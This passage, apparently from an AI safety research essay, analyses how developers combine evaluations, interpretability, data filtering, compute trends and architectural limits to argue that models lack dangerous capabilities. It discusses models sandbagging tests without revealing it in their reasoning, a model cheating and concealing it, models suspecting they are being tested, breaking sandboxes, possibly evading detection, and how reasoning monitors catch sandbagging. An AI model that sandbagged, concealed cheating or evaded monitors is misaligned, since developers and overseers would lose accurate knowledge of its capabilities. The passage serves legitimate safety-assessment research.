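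Subramani calls the test unsystematic, and a model may sometimes guess an answer without taking every step. His explanation, that looping gives the model repeated chances to look up facts in its early layers, is a hypothesis. But the results are consistent with the surprisingly long time horizon that other researchers estimated for Astra without written reasoning. No one would have predicted either finding from a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

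Researchers have to test a model to learn how much of its available depth it uses, and the result again depends on elicitation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used METR's time-horizon method to measure how well models solve easy mathematics problems without writing out steps. Another experiment, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that Claude Opus 4.5's score on such problems rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt contained meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers. Filler allows more parallel computation but adds almost no depth, so the measured limit rose even though the theoretical bound barely changed.

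People can also change the depth of a finished model. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) studied models whose developers added layers gradually during training. Repeating a middle block of layers at inference improved these models' performance on basic reasoning tasks by up to a factor of two, although they had never been trained that way. Anyone with such a model's weights could do the same, so a depth bound for an open model holds only for the version the developer published.

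A developer would have to know how many steps sandbagging takes before using a depth bound to show that a model cannot sandbag without revealing it in its written reasoning. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging takes between zero and three steps like those in his puzzles, and that escaping a developer's control would take many more. If he is right, current models already have enough depth to fail a test on purpose without writing about it. The bound would be more useful against an elaborate plan, provided that the plan can't be broken into short pieces that each look harmless in the text.

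### Models trained on one kind of data

Some models handle only one kind of data. A chess network that takes a board position and returns a move has no way to output text, so it cannot write a phishing email. This argument is as secure as the one about GPT-2 and audio, for the same reason.

The architectural argument is weaker when only the training data is narrow. An ordinary text model trained only on records of chess games will not produce a phishing email, but it can output every letter of the alphabet, and someone could fine-tune it on English. The model hasn't learned to write such emails, but its design doesn't prevent it from learning, so the claim that it lacks this capability depends on how much further training it would need.

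Narrow models can also be dangerous within their own field. A protein model that reads and writes only strings of amino acids cannot explain how to grow a virus, find a supplier or recruit an accomplice. This makes the model alone of little use to a novice who needs guidance at every stage, but it does not rule out danger from a trained biologist who needs one altered protein and can do everything else herself.

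A general-purpose model can also do what a protein model cannot. A coding agent can call the protein model as a tool, explain its output to a novice and suggest next steps. If developers assess the two models separately, they could correctly find that neither can cause the harm alone without anyone having assessed the combination.

### The premise that the design cannot supply

| Limit | What the design establishes | What the developer has to add |
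|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or memory | The model cannot use it unaided | Neither a user nor the model will supply it or do without it |
| Storage | The weights hold no more than a certain number of bits | The harm takes more information than that, and nobody can put it in the prompt |
| Depth | Some long problems are impossible without written steps | The harm requires solving such a problem in hidden reasoning |
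| Narrow inputs and outputs | The model cannot read or write anything else | What it can read and write is not enough to cause the harm |

Everything in the last column comes from the threat model, which evaluators also use to choose proxy tasks. In the earlier troubleshooting example, the engineers were right about how few facts the model could store, but they judged how much those facts mattered using the same mistaken threat model as the people who wrote the tests.

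An architectural argument requires a more complete threat model than an evaluation does. If evaluators overlook one route to the harm, their conclusion may still be right, because a model that fails at the listed routes is often too weak for the missing one as well. An architectural argument fails if even one route, such as the spy's transcript, avoids the operation that the architecture rules out.

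A proven bound doesn't depend on elicitation. It covers every possible prompt, and a model cannot evade it by sandbagging. Suppose, as before, that evaluations have a 10% miss rate, with half the misses caused by defining the danger wrongly and half by failing to elicit the capability. If the developer has correctly identified an operation that the harm requires, and the design excludes it, the model cannot have the capability, even if evaluators prompted it badly. Only the definition failures remain, so the combined miss rate falls to 5%, and the probability that the capability is present falls from 2.4% to 1.2%.

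Few developers of frontier models could argue that their models' architecture rules out a catastrophe. These models read text and images, write and run code, use tools, and reason at length in writing, so it is hard to name an operation that a catastrophe requires and that their design prevents. The argument is easiest to make for small or specialized models, and for the narrower question of what a model can plan without leaving a trace in its text.

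## Combining the evidence in one case

A developer could combine evaluations, interpretability, data, compute trends and architecture as five legs of one safety case. The other four legs add more to the evaluations if they depend on fewer of the same six assumptions. In the table, a leg reuses an assumption if it would lose most of its force were the assumption false. It partly reuses an assumption if it requires only a weaker version of it, or can sometimes reveal that the assumption has failed.

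| Assumption | Evaluations | Interpretability | Data | Compute and trends | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat coverage | Needed: tests follow the list of threats | Partly reused: an open-ended search may find unlisted skills | Reused: filters target listed dangers | Reused: curves plot listed skills | Reused: one overlooked route defeats the limit |
| Task coverage | Needed: untested skills go unseen | Reused: test tasks supply the labels | Partly reused: broad filters also remove untested skills | Reused: scores come from the same tasks | Not needed: the limit holds for every task |
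| Task relevance | Needed: tasks stand in for the harm | Reused: labels record success on proxy tasks | Partly reused: the harm must require the missing data | Reused: curves plot proxy scores | Partly reused: the harm must require the excluded operation |
| Sufficient elicitation | Needed: failure must reflect the model's ceiling | Partly reused: labels often come from test answers | Not needed, unless only tests show that the filter worked | Partly reused: a trend can expose a low score | Not needed: the limit covers every prompt |
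| Threshold placement | Needed: it sets the pass mark | Reused: finding a skill doesn't show its level | Reused: someone decides how much residue is too much | Reused: it sets the distance to danger | Partly reused: only limits on storage or depth need it |
| Persistence | Needed: tests cover today's model | Reused: findings cover today's weights | Reused: users or later training can supply the data | Partly reused: a trend estimates when the claim expires | Partly reused: tools or extra layers can lift some limits |

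None of the four additional lines of evidence relies fully on the assumption that elicitation was sufficient, and this is the only assumption for which that is true. Three of the four rely fully on the assumption that the relevant threats were covered, and three on the assumption that the threshold was set in the right place. The additional evidence therefore protects a developer best against bad prompting and sandbagging, and worst against a wrong description of the danger.

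### What a third and fourth leg add

Suppose, as in the earlier two-leg example, that each leg misses a present capability 10% of the time, and that there is a 5% chance of a misdefined threshold, which defeats every leg at once. When the definition is right, each leg misses 5.3% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that n legs all miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526ⁿ.

The table also shows what happens if the developer cuts the chance of a wrong definition to 1%. The probabilities that the capability is present assume the same 20% prior and no false alarms.

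| Legs, all pointing to absence | All miss, 5% chance of a wrong definition | Capability present | All miss, 1% chance of a wrong definition | Capability present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| Two | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.32% |
| Three | 5.01% | 1.2% | 1.01% | 0.25% |
| Four | 5.00% | 1.2% | 1.00% | 0.25% |

Two legs with the better definition miss about a quarter as often as four legs with the worse one. The 1.3% is lower than the earlier 1.8% for a 1% shared risk because the earlier example held each leg's overall miss rate at 10%, while here improving the definition also lowers that rate.

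All of these inputs are invented, and changing them can change the result. If each leg missed 30% of the time instead of 10%, two legs would both miss 11.6% of the time and four would all miss 5.5% of the time. Extra legs help more when each is weak, but the joint miss rate can't fall below 5% unless at least one leg can work despite a wrong definition. For example, a broad data filter might happen to remove the skill that the threat model omitted. If each of four legs had an independent one-in-five chance of giving a warning despite the wrong definition, the joint miss rate would be 2.0%.

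The result also depends on the prior probability that the model has the capability. With four legs and a 5% shared risk, a prior of 50% gives a 4.8% probability that the capability is present, and a prior of 2% gives 0.1%. The table omits false alarms. If each of the four legs independently flagged 10% of harmless models, a developer who dropped the inability claim after any warning would drop it for 34% of them.

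### METR's assessments of GPT-5 and its successors

In August 2025, METR evaluated whether GPT-5, or models soon to follow, could cause a catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two additions to the capability tests. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. An AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not deliberately underperforming.

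METR took the same approach to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, and its report lists OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that the measured capabilities fitted the trend in effective training compute, and that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. Most of these assurances concern training and compute, and they are the main non-behavioral evidence in the assessment. But METR assumed they were true without verifying them. Several also support the test results instead of providing a separate argument. For instance, if OpenAI had overlooked a better way to prompt the model, both the tests and the assurance about elicitation would have been wrong.

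The other main element was the six-month trend forecast described earlier. METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was already using similarly capable models internally 60 days before release. The upper end of the forecast was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR adopted a more cautious ceiling of 20 hours. It judged that even 20 hours was too low for a model to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to survive as a rogue system.

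That last judgment relied on experience outside the test suite. METR had observed that AI agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on software benchmarks. Some agents could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. These observations give some independent support for task relevance, although they came from earlier models.

The comparison between models was less independent, because the same faulty tasks affected both models' estimates. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, the estimated time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%. The new model would have looked on trend with or without those tasks, so comparing it with the trend could not have revealed the error.

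By June 2026, OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed what it had done. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect more serious misalignment. METR also said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. As in Littlewood and Wright's example of the successful proof, a better result could lower confidence by casting doubt on the method that produced it.

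### OpenAI's open models

When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it could not rely on safeguards that users might remove. It had filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data. It then fine-tuned the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded in the model card that even this version did not reach its "High" capability threshold in either area. METR gave input on the risk assessment, and its summary of the methodology review is dated October 2025.

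Only the filter is non-behavioral evidence. The fine-tuning is a form of elicitation that also tests whether the lack of capability persists. The two complement each other, but a failure after fine-tuning doesn't show that the filter worked, because the model might have been too small or the fine-tuning poor. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have needed to fine-tune an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

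In the earlier example, half of the evaluations' 10% miss rate came from poor elicitation or sandbagging. If worst-case fine-tuning corrected four-fifths of those failures, the miss rate would fall to 6%. Most of the remaining misses would come from defining the danger wrongly. This could have happened with gpt-oss, because the two troubleshooting tests described earlier gave conflicting results on whether the models matched people. Neither the filter nor the fine-tuning could show which test should set the threshold.

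### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It concludes that the model has not reached two higher thresholds, for novel weapons and for automated AI research.

On novel weapons, Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, across its evaluations. Opus 5.5 also has several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, which limit how well it can replace scarce experts. On AI research, Anthropic says the model is at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 but far from replacing the company's researchers, and that internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

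Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in safety cases into seven families, including empirical, comparative, mechanistic and operational evidence. Anthropic's argument uses at least three of them, but evidence from different families can rest on the same assumptions, and Lee and colleagues expect the families to overlap. The comparison with Mythos 5.1 depends on the same tests as the direct results. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic cites nothing about the model's internals, training data or architecture to support either conclusion. The pace of development is the most independent evidence because it doesn't come from test tasks. But it measures what happened inside the company, so a capability that nobody there had yet used would not affect it.

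Anthropic had made similar comparisons earlier in the year. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. As with compute margins, an error in assessing the reference model would carry over to the assessment of the new one.

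Anthropic also says external testing was consistent with its conclusion on AI research. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten business days of access, and asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. METR drafted its summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the result is useful outside evidence but not a second finding that the model is below Anthropic's threshold.

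An earlier review shows why more independent evidence is useful. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff's use of the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case also relied substantially on non-public evidence.

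METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own later evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field. The lack of such reports is evidence that doesn't depend on the survey or on any test suite. But it is limited, because companies might not announce such automation, and it became available only after the release.

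Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and a dispute arose over the AI research threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR had estimated that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. The estimate referred to a newer internal model. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5.2 did not double its research progress. Thezvi objected that the estimate was too close to the threshold to rule out a doubling. The 95% interval ran from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits gave a value of at least two.

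According to thezvi, the day after the release Anthropic stated in an update to its S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on progress it had observed from current ones. Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects, so both statements could be consistent with the evidence. The answers differed because Anthropic applied different parts of the definition, and a probe or a data record would not have helped to choose between them.

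Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic addresses this with interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. This evidence is mainly about how the model will behave, whereas a claim that it lacks a capability is about what it could do.

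### Separate threat models and advance predictions

The most direct way to reduce a shared error in the definition is to have different teams write separate threat models. One team could choose the test tasks while the other, without seeing the first team's list, decides what to filter or what to look for inside the model. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of omitting the skill that matters, and there is a 2% chance that both omit it. With the same 5.3% rate of other misses, both legs would miss 2.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% when they share one threat model.

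Some outside organizations already use their own definitions of dangerous capabilities. METR's threshold for dangerous research automation is a more than tenfold speedup of AI researchers, while Anthropic's is a doubling of the overall rate of progress. An omission in one definition is less likely to appear in the other. But a model that falls short of METR's threshold may still meet Anthropic's. Separate teams therefore need to agree on the harm they are ruling out, but work out independently how a model could cause it.

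A developer can at least state the shared assumption. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim in its argument about misaligned models, so reviewers can challenge it directly. The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is a less independent check because Claude belongs to the model family being assessed.

Making predictions in advance can keep teams from adjusting one line of evidence to fit another. Before anyone runs the evaluations, the data team could predict how close to chance a filtered model will score, and the forecasters could predict its score from compute. If the model does much better than both predictions, each team learns that its method missed something. Teams that see the score first can too easily find an explanation that fits it.

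METR did a modest version of this. It chose the 60-day allowance in its forecast before OpenAI shared any information about the real gap, and it published its projected upper limit months before the period ended. In June 2026, its standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was below the limit projected for April, but the two estimates that didn't count cheating as failure were far above it. A useful prediction therefore has to specify the scoring rules as well as the number.

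METR also recognized that its earlier GPT-5 forecast was partly circular. It had concluded that "incremental" development would be safe, but had defined "incremental" partly by how small the capability gains were. It planned to define future forecasts by inputs such as time or compute, which an assessor can set before seeing the results.

Developers could also commit in advance to what result would cross a threshold. In an exercise on biological and other scientific tasks, graders estimated that reproducing participants' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. If Anthropic had named a number beforehand, the result could have counted more clearly for or against the claim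 that the model had not crossed the threshold.

### Testing the legs on known models

METR used an AI monitor to look for sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning. In testing, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. On the model's real transcripts, it raised seven alarms, which METR reviewed and judged to be false. If the 79% rate applied to real sandbagging, a clean result would divide the odds of sandbagging by nearly five. METR still described its evidence as weak, partly because the sample of transcripts was small.

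That test measured one method's miss rate. To measure dependence, researchers would need to run several methods on the same models and count how often they miss together. They could extend the blind trial described earlier to 100 models, each with a planted harmless skill, and two search teams using different methods. If the methods were independent and each missed 10% of the time, there would be only about an 8% chance that both teams missed the skill in three or more of the same models. With a joint miss rate of 5.3%, that chance would be about 90%.

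If the researchers plant only skills from the developer's threat model, the experiment can't reveal a mistake in that threat model. People outside the project would therefore have to choose some of the skills, including ones that the developer considers harmless. The same study could include models from which researchers had removed a skill, to measure false alarms. Running the study on a frontier-sized model would be expensive, and results from smaller models might not apply to larger ones.

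### Looking for a model that defeats every leg

Because a developer is likely to have blind spots about its own system, Barrett and colleagues recommend giving outside challengers the explicit job of searching for defeaters, which are reasons why the developer's safety argument might fail. They also propose ranking defeaters by how likely they are, how much they would lower confidence, and how much work they would take to resolve.

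They tried estimating such probabilities with a variant of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and then revises them. They used language models as the experts, which makes the process easier to repeat. But the panelists aren't necessarily independent, because models from different companies can make the same mistake, as the coding experiment by Ron and colleagues showed.

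In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked for defeaters by considering whether a poor scaffold, faulty tasks, its treatment of cheating, or deliberate sabotage could have made the model look much weaker than it was. When METR both removed the faulty tasks and counted cheating as success, the estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with a range from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR considered even this result far from concerning.

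Those doubts all concerned whether the score was too low. A challenger to the whole case could instead describe a model that fails at long software tasks but is unusually good at choosing which experiments to run. Such a model might greatly speed up AI research even if its time horizon stayed on trend and OpenAI's assurances about training and elicitation were all true.

In that scenario, a faster pace of research inside the company might be a warning sign, because research would speed up no matter how the model helped. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to analyze how much AI automation is accelerating their progress. The warning could come late, since Anthropic says in the S-1 passage quoted by thezvi that it has failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.
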